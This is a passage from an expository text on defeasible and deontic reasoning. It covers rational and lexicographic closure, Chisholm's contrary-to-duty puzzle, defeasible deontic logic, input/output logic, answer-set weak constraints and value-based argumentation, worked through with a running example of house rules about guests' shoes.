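So Ben need not take off his shoes. The brace rule takes priority because its condition is exceptional by the standards of the other rules, and nobody has programmed that priority into the household computer. Anna should still take off her shoes, and so should a red-haired guest.

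If the brace rule said only "people in a brace need not take off their shoes", without mentioning guests, it would not be narrower than the shoe rule, since some people in braces are not guests. Both rules would have rank 0, a guest in a brace would be exceptional for both, and nothing would follow about Ben's shoes. In the same way, rational closure gives a single set of conclusions about Nixon that leaves open whether he is a pacifist.

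It also follows that guests normally do not wear a brace, since "guest" has rank 0 and "guest ∧ brace" has rank 1. This resembles the earlier inference about Ben's leg from a house rule, but here the conclusion is only a presumption, which we drop when we see the brace. The default with "exempt" in its justification avoided even this presumption. But *Another perspective on Default Reasoning* (Lehmann, 1995) shows that defaults of that form break rational monotony. We conclude that a guest should take off their shoes without concluding that the guest is not exempt, yet we withdraw the conclusion about shoes when we learn of an exemption. To keep rational monotony, we would have to presume that guests are not exempt.

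### The greeting that drowns

Ben's brace has nothing to do with greeting Ruth, so he should still greet her, but rational closure does not give this result. "Guest ∧ brace" has rank 1. "Guest ∧ brace ∧ ¬greet" also has rank 1, because the greeting rule it conflicts with has rank 0, and we dropped that rule along with the shoe rule before a guest in a brace became possible. Since the two ranks are equal, guest ∧ brace |~ greet fails the test. Being exempt from one rule has exempted Ben from every other rule about guests, which is known as the *drowning problem*.

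Lehmann and Magidor knew of such cases and defended their answer with an example. Most Swedes are tall and blond, and we are about to meet Jon, a short Swede. Lehmann and Magidor would not infer that Jon is blond. If we later find that most short Swedes are blond, we can add a rule that says so. But if we had inferred that Jon is blond and then found that only half of short Swedes are, we could not remove the inference by adding "short Swedes are normally not blond". That rule is false, and the language has no way to say that neither it nor its opposite holds.

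The defence works less well for norms. There is usually an answer to whether a guest in a brace should greet the host, so Ruth could correct a mistaken inference by adding the true rule. Under the cautious policy, she has to restate the greeting rule and every other house rule for guests in braces. With twenty rules, an exception to one would require her to restate the other nineteen.

### Keeping as many rules as possible

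Lehmann later traced the difficulty to two ways of reading a default. On the *prototypical* reading, the house rules describe the typical guest, so we can infer nothing about Ben from them once we know he is not typical. On the *presumptive* reading, each rule is a separate presumption that stands until there is evidence against it. The brace is evidence against only the presumption about shoes.

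The *lexicographic closure* is Lehmann's formal version of the presumptive reading. Benferhat and colleagues had proposed it independently in 1993, according to *The lexicographic closure as a revision process*, a paper that connects it with belief revision. It keeps the ranks but also counts how many rules fail in each situation, where a rule fails if its condition is true and its conclusion false. When comparing two situations, we first count the failures among the highest-ranking rules, and go down a rank only if there is a tie. A guest in a brace can be in four situations:

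| Should take off shoes | Should greet | Rules that fail | Level in rational closure | Failures at rank 1, then rank 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | shoe | 1 | 0, 1 |
| no | no | shoe, greeting | 1 | 0, 2 |
| yes | yes | brace | 2 | 1, 0 |
| yes | no | brace, greeting | 2 | 1, 1 |

In rational closure, only the highest-ranking failure affects the level, so the top two rows tie. Counting the failures breaks the tie, leaving the top row, in which Ben keeps his shoes on and greets Ruth, as the most normal situation. *A reconstruction of the multipreference closure* (2019) describes a narrower class as inheriting as many of the wider class's properties as possible, with more specific properties taking precedence.

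The conclusion that Ben should greet the host depends on how Ruth writes her rules. If she combines two of them into "guests should take off their shoes and greet the host", the combined rule fails for Ben whether or not he greets the host, so the conclusion is lost again. Adding "guests should greet the host" as a separate rule restores it, even though the combined rule already implies that rule. Rational closure is not sensitive in this way, because adding a rule it already contains never changes it.

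Adding a redundant rule can also remove a conclusion. Suppose we presume that Anna will come and that Dan will come. If we hear that Anna is not coming, we still expect Dan. But the two presumptions together imply that either both will come or neither will. If we add this as a third presumption, the news about Anna means we no longer expect Dan, because his coming would violate the third presumption just as his staying away would violate the second. Lehmann admits that this sensitivity is probably a drawback, but thinks that any presumptive reading has it. The lexicographic closure is also harder to compute.

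This drawback seems acceptable for a household or a legal code, because people who draft rules already decide carefully what counts as a separate rule. It would be harder to accept if a program extracted the rules from text, where the division into sentences is partly accidental.

### Three composers

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker objected to rational monotony. His example, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Stalnaker’s Counter-Example to Rational Monotony*, starts from the beliefs that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. We then learn that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots. They could both be Italian or both be French, so we no longer believe that Verdi is Italian or that Bizet is French. We still believe that Satie is French.

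Next we learn that Verdi and Satie are compatriots too. We had not expected this to be false, since Verdi might have been French. By rational monotony, we must keep believing that Satie is French, and so conclude that all three are. Yet all three might just as well be Italian, so it seems reasonable to suspend judgement about Satie.

Lehmann answers a case of this form. If all three are French, only our original belief about Verdi was wrong, whereas two of our beliefs were wrong if all three are Italian. Fewer errors are more plausible, so we should continue to believe that Satie is French.

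The reply depends on treating a lack of preference as a tie. After the first piece of news, we have no reason to give up the belief about Verdi rather than the one about Bizet, so a ranked model treats being wrong about Verdi and being wrong about Bizet as equally normal. Being wrong about both Bizet and Satie is less normal than being wrong about Bizet alone, so it must also be less normal than being wrong about Verdi. Someone who shares Stalnaker's intuition can refuse to compare the error about Verdi with the others, and then this conclusion doesn't follow.

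With norms, it often seems right to leave some situations uncompared. Ruth may have no view on which of two presumptions about her guests is stronger, and she can't get one by counting. She could drop rational monotony and keep the six basic rules, which allow uncompared situations. But she would then need another reason to apply the shoe rule to red-haired guests.

### "Normally" and "in most cases"

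If we read "guests normally take off their shoes" as a statistic, such as "at least nine guests in ten do", cautious monotonicity and the rule And can both fail. Suppose that out of a hundred guests, ninety take off their shoes, ninety greet Ruth, and only eighty do both. Then guests normally do each of these things but do not normally do both, which breaks And. Of the ninety who greet Ruth, only eighty, or 89 per cent, take off their shoes, which breaks cautious monotonicity. Kraus and colleagues point out that any fixed threshold below certainty causes problems of this kind.

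The *lottery paradox*, usually credited to the philosopher Henry Kyburg, is the best-known example. A lottery has a thousand tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 99.9 per cent chance of losing, so with a threshold of 99 per cent we expect each ticket to lose. The And rule combines these expectations into the expectation that all the tickets will lose, although we know that one will win.

Lehmann and Magidor compare their theory with a different probabilistic reading that Ernest Adams had studied. On Adams's definition, a set of rules entails a |~ b if we can make the probability of b given a as close to 1 as we like by making the rules' conditional probabilities close enough to 1. Formally, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that whenever each rule has a conditional probability of at least 1 − δ, the probability of b given a is at least 1 − ε.

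Under Adams's definition, the And rule holds. If b and c each have a probability of at least 1 − δ given a, they are both true with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ given a, so setting δ to ε/2 makes that probability at least 1 − ε. The lottery paradox no longer arises, because its premises cannot all be accepted together. If one of a thousand tickets must win, at least one ticket has a chance of winning of 0.001 or more, so the probabilities of losing cannot all approach 1. For a finite set of rules whose probabilities can all approach 1 together, Adams's definition yields exactly the same conclusions as the six basic rules.

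Ranked models have a similar interpretation. Lehmann and Magidor make each level ε times as probable as the level below it and let ε shrink towards zero. The probability of b given a then approaches 1 exactly when a |~ b holds in the model. Few regularities about birds or guests are nearly this strong, so Adams's reading is better understood as a test of which inferences are safe than as a description of how often birds fly.

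Norms are even further from statistics. Suppose Ruth runs a clinic for knee injuries and nearly all her guests wear a brace. Her shoe rule and its exception are as sensible as before, but adding "guests normally wear a brace" makes the rules inconsistent. By cautious monotonicity, guests in a brace should take off their shoes, while the exception exempts them, so a guest in a brace is impossible. By cut, any guest is then impossible. "Normally" in a norm therefore has to mean something like "in the cases that the rule is made for", and those may be a minority. Facts about how common braces are need a separate ordering.

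A norm can also hold when most people break it. We can accept both that guests normally should take off their shoes and that they normally do not, because "should take off" and "takes off" are different sentences, and the frequency of violations affects only the second. If a program used one symbol for both, it would have to infer that guests normally take off their shoes and that they normally do not. By the And rule, these combine into a contradiction, so a guest would again be impossible. Separate symbols prevent the contradiction, but nothing in these logics connects them, so the program still cannot infer that a guest standing on the carpet in shoes has broken a norm.

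## Obligations that can be overridden and obligations that can be broken

Dan and Ben are both standing on Ruth's carpet in their shoes. Ben is wearing his leg brace, but Dan has no brace and no permission from Ruth. The logics described so far can derive what each of them should do, but cannot compare that with what each has done. Ben's brace makes him an exception to Ruth's norm, whereas Dan has violated it and owes her an apology.

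This problem does not arise for defaults about facts. If Tweety doesn't fly, she is an exception to the rule about birds, and it makes no sense to say she has broken it. If we treated Ruth's norm as a default about what guests do, Dan's shoes would make him an exception too, and nobody could violate the norm.

*Deontic logic*, the logic of obligation and permission, avoids this by putting a sign for "ought", O, in front of ordinary sentences. Until now, the "should" was part of the symbol off(x), which meant that x should take off their shoes. From here on, *remove* means that a guest takes off their shoes, and O remove means that the guest ought to. Dan's situation is O remove and ¬remove, which is a violation but not a contradiction. Ben's is ¬O remove and ¬remove. The notation also distinguishes "need not take them off", which is ¬O remove, from "must keep them on", which is O¬remove.

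### Standard deontic logic and Chisholm's puzzle

The best-known system, *standard deontic logic*, adds O to classical logic. It defines "p is forbidden" as O¬p and "p is permitted" as ¬O¬p. Each possible world has at least one world that is ideal by its standards, and Op is true if p is true in all of those ideal worlds. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, give these principles:

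- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- D: Op → ¬O¬p, so nothing is both obligatory and forbidden
- Inheritance: if p logically implies q, then Op implies Oq

Dan causes no trouble here, because the actual world need not be ideal. The trouble starts with his apology, which is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, one that arises because somebody has violated another. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about such obligations. It has four sentences:

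1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The four sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. With h for "Jones goes to help" and t for "Jones tells them", the translation closest to the English is O h, O(h → t), ¬h → O¬t and ¬h. A contradiction follows in four steps:

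1. By K, O(h → t) gives O h → O t.
2. Since O h, it follows that O t.
3. Since ¬h and ¬h → O¬t, it follows that O¬t.
4. By D, O t implies ¬O¬t, which contradicts step 3.

We could translate the second sentence as h → O t instead. Then O t no longer follows, because Jones does not go. But a classical "if … then" with a false condition is true, so the second sentence follows from the fourth and adds nothing. Or we could translate the third sentence as O(¬h → ¬t). This follows from O h by inheritance, because h logically implies ¬h → ¬t. But h also implies ¬h → t, so it is equally obligatory that if Jones stays at home, he tells the neighbours he is coming. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes the same problem in many similar systems, where the translated sentences are either inconsistent or fail some other plausible condition, such as independence.

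The failure arises in the semantics because Jones goes to help in every ideal world, and those worlds therefore contain no information about what he should do if he stays at home.

Two other puzzles arise even when nobody has done anything wrong. In *Plato's dilemma*, a woman has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child needs to go to hospital. She can't do both, so the obligation to meet the friend implies an obligation not to help the child. By D, this contradicts her obligation to help, and the contradiction implies that everything is obligatory. *Ross's paradox* arises from inheritance. If you ought to mail a letter, then you ought to mail it or burn it, and it seems you could fulfil this second obligation by burning it.

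### Obligations as defaults

In the early 1990s, John Horty proposed reading obligations as default rules. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017) lists his proposal among the candidates for a new standard in deontic logic. On this reading, a default's conclusion is something the agent ought to do, and an extension is a set of obligations that the agent could fulfil together.

In Plato's dilemma, the theory contains a default for meeting the friend, a default for helping the child, and the fact that the woman can't do both. It has two extensions, one for each duty. If an obligation must be in at least one extension, she ought to meet the friend and she ought to help the child, but it doesn't follow that she ought to do both, and nothing else becomes obligatory. If an obligation must be in every extension, it follows only that she ought to do one or the other.

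These two policies correspond to two views in ethics. On the credulous policy, the woman faces a real moral conflict and will fail in a duty whatever she does. On the sceptical policy, she can do everything she ought to do. If we think she owes her friend an apology after visiting the hospital, that favours the credulous policy, since she would be apologising for failing in a duty.

Exceptions work as they do in ordinary default logic, but violations need more care. Suppose the shoe default concludes "Dan takes off his shoes", and we add the fact that he has not. The default's justification is now inconsistent with the facts, so the default can't apply, just as it couldn't if Dan wore a brace. Likewise, the fact that Jones stays at home blocks the default about going. The default about staying at home still applies, so he ought not to tell the neighbours he is coming. This is the right advice,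 but the theory no longer implies that he ought to have gone.

### Defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible deontic logic keeps obligations and facts apart from the start. It has three kinds of rule. A *strict rule*, written →, has no exceptions. A *defeasible rule*, written ⇒, supports its conclusion unless something defeats it. A *defeater*, written ⇝, can block a conclusion but cannot support one. A *superiority relation*, written >, records which of two conflicting rules wins. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, mark rules about obligations with O and rules about permissions with P. In this notation, Ruth's household has the following rules:

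- r1: guest ⇒O remove ⊗ apologise
- r2: brace ⇝O ¬remove
- r3: told_to_keep ⇒P ¬remove, with r3 > r1

The sign ⊗ links obligations in a chain. Rule r1 requires a guest to take off their shoes and, if they don't, to apologise. Strict rules are useful for definitions, such as "a splint counts as a brace". *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives a similar example from traffic law. To treat "you may turn right at a red light" as an exception to "do not proceed at a red light", a program needs a rule that turning right counts as proceeding.

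A conclusion is *definitely* provable if it follows from facts and strict rules alone. Otherwise, O q is *defeasibly* provable when three conditions hold:

1. There is a strict or defeasible rule for O q, and everything in its condition is provable.
2. O¬q is not definitely provable.
3. Every rule against O q fails in one of two ways. Either part of its condition is demonstrably unprovable, or an applicable rule for O q ranks above it.

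The rules against O q include defeaters and rules that make ¬q obligatory or permitted. The plain fact ¬q does not count against O q, because people can fail to do what they ought to do. A later item in a chain also requires proof that each earlier item was obligatory and that the agent did not do it.

We can now work through four guests, including Eva, whom Ruth has told to keep her shoes on.

- **Anna** is a guest, so r1 applies. Rules r2 and r3 do not, because we can prove neither a brace nor permission. She ought to take off her shoes.
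- **Ben** also meets the condition of r1, but r2 applies to him and r1 does not rank above it. Condition 3 fails, so he has no obligation to take off his shoes. The chain can't move on to the apology, because he has broken no obligation.
- **Dan** ought to take off his shoes for the same reasons as Anna. He has not done so, so the chain moves on and he ought to apologise. He still ought to take off his shoes as well.
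- **Eva** has no obligation to take off her shoes, because r3 counts against r1. And since r3 ranks above r1, we can also prove that she is permitted to keep them on.

The chain gives the verdicts Ruth wanted, but it also treats an apology as compliance, which she might not want. Governatori and colleagues consider a contract that requires a customer to pay an invoice within seven days, or failing that with 5 per cent interest, or failing that with 10 per cent. They treat a customer who pays late with 10 per cent interest as having complied, and one chained rule gives this result. If each step had a separate rule, the customer would have violated two clauses. In Ruth's house, an apology should not count as complying while Dan keeps his shoes on, so she should use two rules, "guest ⇒O remove" and "O remove, ¬remove ⇒O apologise". The second is possible because a rule's condition can mention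 an obligation.

Chisholm's sentences become the rules "⇒O h", "h ⇒O t" and "¬h ⇒O ¬t", with the fact ¬h. The first and third rules apply, so Jones ought to go and ought not to tell the neighbours he is coming. The second rule applies only if he actually goes, so there is no contradiction. If we changed the second rule's condition to O h, meaning "he ought to go", it would conflict with the third rule, and neither would give a conclusion until we ranked them.

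This logic is sceptical, so when two obligations conflict and neither is ranked above the other, it derives neither. Without a ranking, it doesn't derive that the woman in Plato's dilemma ought to help her child, or that she ought to meet her friend for dinner. Under Horty's credulous policy, she has both duties.

### Permission and the absence of a prohibition

A *weak permission* exists because nothing prohibits the act, while a *strong permission* comes from an explicit norm. Ruth has never mentioned hats, so her guests have weak permission to wear them indoors. Eva has strong permission to keep her shoes on because Ruth said she could. Standard deontic logic defines permission as ¬O¬p, so it cannot represent strong permission separately. The difference matters when rules conflict. If Ruth bans all outdoor clothing from the living room, the weak permission to wear hats there disappears,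 but Eva's strong permission still counts against applying the ban to her shoes.

Weak permissions can also be misleading. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, one rule prohibits vehicles from entering a park, another obliges them to enter in an emergency, and neither rule has priority. In an emergency, we can prove neither obligation, so both entering and staying out are weakly permitted. An ambulance driver might think someone has approved either choice, when in fact the two rules have blocked each other.

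It is also a mistake to write a permission as an obligation. Suppose drivers may not make a U-turn at traffic lights unless a sign permits it. If the exception is written as a rule that makes U-turns obligatory, and that rule overrides the prohibition, every driver who reaches the sign has to turn round. Likewise, Ben would be obliged to keep his shoes on in Ruth's house. Governatori and colleagues propose two alternatives, a defeater such as r2 or a permissive rule such as r3, and find little difference between them. Permissive rules can also contain ordered lists. For example, United States copyright law allows a copyright owner to recover actual damages or choose statutory damages instead. Two permissive rules never conflict, because a person can be permitted to do something and also permitted not to do it.

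The examples from legislation combine permissions with chains. An Australian act of 2009 prohibits engaging in credit activities without a licence and sets a civil penalty of 2,000 units. One rule contains the prohibition followed by the penalty, and a higher-ranking permissive rule exempts licence holders.

Farjami (2024), in *AI Alignment and Normative Reasoning*, lists two kinds of permission besides weak permission and exemption. *Static* permissions follow from explicit permissive norms. *Dynamic* permissions limit what a legislator may prohibit. Piazza and Sabatini illustrate the dynamic kind with a norm under which banning the printing of certain cartoons would also forbid people to express themselves freely. Because free expression is explicitly permitted, printing the cartoons is permitted too, although no norm explicitly permits it.

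### Norms as pairs

A rule such as "Guests ought to take off their shoes" can be in force or not, but it is not obvious that it can be true or false. *Input/output logic*, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, therefore represents a norm as a pair (a, x) rather than as a sentence. The pair means that x ought to be the case given a. It has no truth value and works like an instruction for deriving an obligation from a situation.

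Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, describes four basic ways of computing the output of a set of norms N for a set of facts A. The simplest is

out₁(N, A) = Cn(N(Cn(A)))

where Cn(A) is the set of everything that follows classically from A. We first work out what follows from the facts, then collect x from every pair (a, x) whose condition is among those consequences, and finally add everything that follows from what we have collected. The second way adds reasoning by cases, the third feeds the output back in as input, and the fourth does both.

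Suppose the norms are (guest, remove) and (guest ∧ ¬remove, apologise), and the facts about Dan are guest and ¬remove. The simplest operation then outputs remove and apologise. The fact ¬remove does not pass into the output, so there is no contradiction. If we had written the shoe norm as a classical "if guest, then remove", Dan's behaviour would have made the theory inconsistent.

Chisholm's norms are (⊤, h), (h, t) and (¬h, ¬t), where ⊤ is a condition that always holds, and the input is ¬h. The simplest operation outputs h and ¬t, and therefore their conjunction. This means that Jones ought to go without telling anyone, which the second norm was meant to prevent. If we feed the output back in, h triggers the second norm, so the output contains both t and ¬t, and therefore every other formula.

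*Constrained* input/output logic removes norms until the output is consistent with a chosen set of constraints C. The procedure has three steps:

1. Find every subset N′ of the norms for which out(N′, A) is consistent with C.
2. Keep the largest of these subsets, meaning those to which we could add no further norm without losing consistency.
3. Compute the output of each one, and accept either what all the outputs share (the sceptical policy) or whatever any of them contains (the credulous policy).

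For Jones, the constraint is that he does not go. Any subset containing (⊤, h) outputs h, which contradicts this constraint, so the only largest subset consistent with it consists of the other two norms. The output is ¬t and its consequences. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) uses the same procedure, with the sceptical policy, to connect input/output logic with a preference-based theory of conditional obligation.

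Steen notes that the output omits the obligation Jones has violated, although it is in principle still in force. Likewise, Dan should apologise, but his obligation to take off his shoes is missing from the output. The output therefore looks the same whether a norm was removed because someone broke it or because an exception applied. *A geometrical view of I/O logic* (2019) points out that one can read a departure from a norm as a violation or as an exception, and that the approach still needs a mechanism for handling both readings.

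Ben is also a guest with his shoes on, so he meets the condition of the apology norm. The conditions in these pairs are plain factual sentences, so this one can mention the shoes on his feet but not the violation of another norm. Ruth could add "and has no brace" to the condition, but then we would have to prove that Dan has no brace before we could conclude that he owes an apology. The same difficulty made the longer classical rule unusable for Anna.

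Input/output logic nevertheless has practical uses. According to Steen, a legal knowledge base called DAPRECO uses a version of it to encode much of the European Union's data protection regulation. Steen's own program, *rio*, computes a finite list from which all the obligations in a situation follow. Without such a list, a user would have to guess obligations and test them one at a time.

### Violations as penalties

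Answer set programming can also represent norms that people can break. An ordinary constraint excludes any answer set, or set of conclusions, that violates it, whereas a *weak constraint* only penalizes it. Each weak constraint has a weight and a level, and the solver looks for the answer set with the smallest penalties, minimizing those at the highest level first.

The encoding by Hatschka and colleagues starts with a common core for all norms. For each action, the solver guesses whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. The core excludes guesses in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, and guesses in which the agent omits an obligatory action or does a forbidden one. It also puts a small penalty on every obligation and prohibition, so that none appears without a reason. Ruth's norms add two weak constraints:

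```
:~ -o(remove), not exempt.                   [1:2]
:~ -do(remove), -o(apologise), not exempt.   [1:2]
```

The first line penalises any answer set in which taking off shoes is not obligatory, unless the guest is exempt. The second penalises any answer set in which a non-exempt guest keeps their shoes on and has no obligation to apologise. Both penalties have weight 1 at level 2.

For Anna, the best answer set contains the obligation to take off her shoes. Dan has kept his on, so the core excludes that obligation and the first penalty is unavoidable. The solver can still avoid the second penalty by making an apology obligatory. Ben is exempt and incurs neither penalty. So the obligation to take off shoes is missing from the answer sets for both Dan and Ben, and only the penalty shows that Dan has violated a norm.

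The exemption has to appear in both lines. Hatschka and colleagues make the same choice for the *fence puzzle*, in which a cottage should have no fence, any fence it does have should be white, and a cottage by the sea may have a fence. A fence by the sea violates nothing, so they conclude that it need not be white. They also warn against rewriting the contrary-to-duty obligation (that any fence should be white) as the exception "a fence is allowed if it is white", because away from the sea a white fence is better than a brown one but still violates the obligation to have no fence.

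The encoding solves Plato's dilemma by putting the duty to the child on a higher level than the duty to attend the dinner. Weights within a level can represent subtler comparisons. If three small obligations together matter as much as one large one, each gets a third of the large one's weight. Ross's paradox does not arise, since neither of the two best answer sets contains an obligation to burn the letter. The two sets differ only in whether the agent burns the letter as well as mailing it, and a further constraint can exclude doing both. All this is possible because the core leaves out the parts of standard deontic logic that cause the paradoxes.

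### Proofs that carry their own exceptions

An answer set shows which obligations hold but not how they follow from the norms. Piazza and Sabatini's proof system, published in December 2025, shows each step of the derivation. Every line of a derivation carries two lists, one of things that must be provable and one of things that must not be. The derivation counts as a proof only if every line meets the conditions in its own lists. Separate labels mark lines about facts, obligations and permissions.

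Ruth's norm can therefore list "wears a brace" among the facts that must not be provable. The fact that Dan has kept his shoes on is not on that list, so he is still obliged to take them off. Piazza and Sabatini's example of a sanction is a parking fine, which requires both the fact that someone has double-parked and the obligation not to. Likewise, Dan owes an apology because he ought to have taken off his shoes and hasn't, while Ben doesn't owe one because he had no such obligation.

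An obligation can depend on a fact that we only presume by default. For example, adults are normally employed, and employed people ought to file an income-tax form. If we know only that Mary is an adult, we presume that she is employed and conclude that she ought to file one. If we learn that she is a university student, we can no longer presume that she is employed, so the obligation disappears.

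Piazza and Sabatini's version of Chisholm's puzzle has a manager who ought to review a budget and submit it for approval, but who ought not to submit it if she has not reviewed it. They add a check that obligations must be consistent with the facts used in the derivation. Without this check, we could prove that a manager who has not reviewed the budget ought to review it and not submit it. The check lets us prove only that she ought not to submit it, unless we leave out the fact that she has not reviewed it, in which case the duty to review it holds. In the parking example, however, the same check would remove the prohibition on double-parking once someone has double-parked, and the fine depends on that prohibition. The person writing the norms therefore has to decide, case by case, whether a violated obligation should still be used in further inferences.

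Other puzzles also require additions by hand. Blocking Ross's inference requires listing "mail it or burn it" as a conclusion not to draw, and "mail it or shred it" would need its own entry. We let a narrower norm override a wider one by comparing the norms in pairs and writing the narrower norm's condition into the wider norm as an exception. But the system is complete, meaning that an obligation is provable exactly when it belongs to at least one extension, where extensions are defined much as in Łukaszewicz's variant of default logic. Steen writes that constrained input/output logic has no known proof theory, and Piazza and Sabatini think their method could be adapted to provide one.

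### Which puzzles each system solves

| System | Duties after a violation | Conflict with no ranking | Exceptions | "Mail it or burn it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deontic logic | contradiction or redundant sentences | everything is obligatory | contradiction | follows |
| Obligations as defaults | only the new duty | both duties, or a duty to do one of them | handled once written in or ranked | follows |
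| Defeasible deontic logic | the old duty and the new one | neither duty | handled by defeaters, permissions or ranking | cannot be expressed |
| Constrained input/output logic | only the new duty | both duties, or a duty to do one of them | need rankings or longer conditions | follows |
| Weak constraints | the new duty, with a penalty for the old | one best answer set for each duty | handled once listed | does not follow |
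| Proofs with lists | depends on the checks chosen | each duty, but not both together | handled once listed | blocked if listed |

Defeasible deontic logic suits the example of Ruth's hallway best because it distinguishes Dan from Ben without extra conditions on the apology and can represent Eva's permission. It avoids Ross's paradox only because its conclusions are single statements or their negations, so it cannot directly express a duty to bring either dessert or salad. The weak-constraint encoding can express that duty, but it has no separate category for permissions.

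As with ordinary defaults, none of these systems can recognise an excuse that nobody has recorded. If the household computer has no record of Dan's bandaged foot, Ruth will demand an apology he does not owe.

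## Norms that differ between cultures and values that rank differently

A household computer that serves both Ruth and Carl can't simply store both "guests ought to take off their shoes" and "guests ought to keep their shoes on", because they conflict. Ranking them would not help, since neither is an exception to the other. We could add the place to each rule, as in "guests in Ruth's home ought to take off their shoes". This is easy for two houses and one rule, but for whole cultures it would mean adding a condition to every rule about greetings, gifts, food and clothing, including rules that most of the cultures share.

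### A separate context for each group

Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense for computers, deals with this by dividing its knowledge into *microtheories*. Each microtheory contains statements that hold in one context, such as a culture, a historical period or a novel. McCarthy wrote ist(c, p) for "p is true in context c". In his notation, the computer stores:

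ist(ruth, guests ought to take off their shoes)

ist(carl, guests ought to keep their shoes on)

There is no contradiction, because a reasoner can use each rule only inside its own context.

Contexts can also inherit from one another. Suppose a shared context called *visits* contains the rules that guests ought to greet the host and ought to keep their shoes on. Carl's context inherits both rules and adds nothing. Ruth's inherits both and adds her own rule about shoes, which has to override the inherited one. This works only if the inherited rule is a default. If it were strict, Ruth's context would contain a contradiction, although Carl's would be unaffected.

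The computer also has to determine which context applies. "Follow the norms of the house you are in" is a good rule for visits, but it doesn't cover a party that Ruth and Carl hold together in a rented hall. If they have to agree on one rule for the evening, the contexts don't help, because they include each household's requirements but not the reasons for them.

### Arguments that attack one another

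Reasons are the starting point of a theory that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. Dung represents a dispute as a graph in which the points are arguments and the arrows are attacks. Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, gives the main definitions:

- An argument is *acceptable* with respect to a set S if some member of S attacks each of its attackers.
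- S is *admissible* if no member attacks another and every member is acceptable with respect to S.
- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set.

The *grounded extension* is a more cautious choice. To find it, we accept every argument that has no attackers, discard the arguments that these attack, and repeat until nothing changes. Suppose the dispute is about Ben:

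1. Ben is a guest, so he ought to take off his shoes.
2. Ben is wearing a leg brace, so the shoe rule does not apply to him.
3. The brace is part of a fancy-dress costume, so it does not exempt him.

Argument 3 attacks argument 2, which attacks argument 1. Nothing attacks argument 3, so we accept it and discard argument 2. Argument 1 then has no remaining attacker, so Ben ought to take off his shoes. When a finite graph has no cycles, as here, the grounded extension is also the only preferred extension. In the Nixon diamond, the two arguments attack each other, so the grounded extension is empty and there are two preferred extensions.

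Dung's theory takes its arguments as given. ASPIC+, a framework developed mainly by Henry Prakken and Sanjay Modgil, builds them from premises by applying strict and defeasible rules. One can attack such an argument by denying an uncertain premise, or by rebutting or undercutting a step that uses a defeasible rule. Argument 2 undercuts argument 1. Undercutting succeeds however the arguments rank, but a rebuttal or an attack on a premise fails if its target ranks higher. Dung's definitions then determine which arguments to accept. We could therefore give Ruth and Carl the same rules but different rankings.

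### Two households, one stock of arguments

Bench-Capon derives the ranking from values. He follows the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who held that people can disagree about what to do without any of them making a logical error, because they may weigh the same values differently. In Bench-Capon's framework, each argument promotes one value, and an *audience* is an ordering of the values. An attack succeeds for an audience unless that audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's.

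Suppose Ruth and Carl both know these two arguments, which attack each other:

- *Carpet*: Guests ought to take off their shoes, because shoes bring in dirt. This promotes cleanliness.
- *Socks*: Guests ought to keep their shoes on, because standing around in socks is embarrassing. This promotes ease.

Ruth ranks cleanliness above ease. For her, the attack from *carpet* succeeds and the attack from *socks* fails, so she accepts only *carpet*. Carl ranks ease above cleanliness, so he accepts only *socks*. They disagree even though neither has overlooked an argument.

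Ruth now points out that a host can put out slippers, so nobody has to stand around in socks. This argument attacks *socks* and also promotes ease. Since the two arguments share a value, the attack succeeds for everybody, Carl included. He has to give up *socks*, and nothing else opposes *carpet*. Bench-Capon calls an argument *objectively acceptable* if every audience accepts it, as both now accept *carpet*. Ruth has persuaded Carl without changing his priorities, by arguing from the value he cares about most. (Carl could reply that wearing other people's slippers is even more embarrassing, and they would disagree again.)

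Bench-Capon treats facts as a value that every audience must rank highest, because disliking a fact doesn't make it false. Suppose Carl has a stone floor that he hoses down every evening. This fact defeats *carpet* for his house, even for someone with Ruth's priorities. So two groups can have the same values and opposite norms, and a program that infers a culture's values from its norms could easily get the values wrong.

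An audience with a complete ranking of the values has exactly one preferred extension, provided that no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value. In a cycle with more than one value, at least one argument with the lowest-ranked value attacks an argument with a higher-ranked value. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle.

The framework is less tidy when attacks go only one way. In an example that Bench-Capon takes from legal theory, a diabetic called Hal loses his insulin through no fault of his own. He enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out, and uses some of hers. There are four arguments:

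- A: Hal was justified, because people may use others' property to save their lives (life).
- B: It is wrong to infringe other people's property rights (property). This attacks A.
- C: If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights (property). This attacks B.
- D: Nobody should die for being poor, so Hal could take the insulin even if he couldn't pay, and he need not pay even if he can (life). This attacks C.

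Without D, both audiences accept A and C, so Hal may take the insulin but must compensate Carla. Once we add D, an audience that ranks life above property rejects C and no longer requires compensation. It still accepts A, because B's attack on A fails. In one of Dung's graphs, which have no values, D would defeat C and B would then defeat A, so Hal could no longer justify taking the insulin, even though D was meant to help him.

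But the audience that puts life first accepts B as well as A, because D defeats C, B's only attacker. It therefore accepts both that Hal was justified and that it is wrong to infringe property rights. This makes sense if we read B as a reason that still counts but is outweighed by another. A program that acts on the result would need to distinguish accepted arguments that are verdicts from those that are only reasons.

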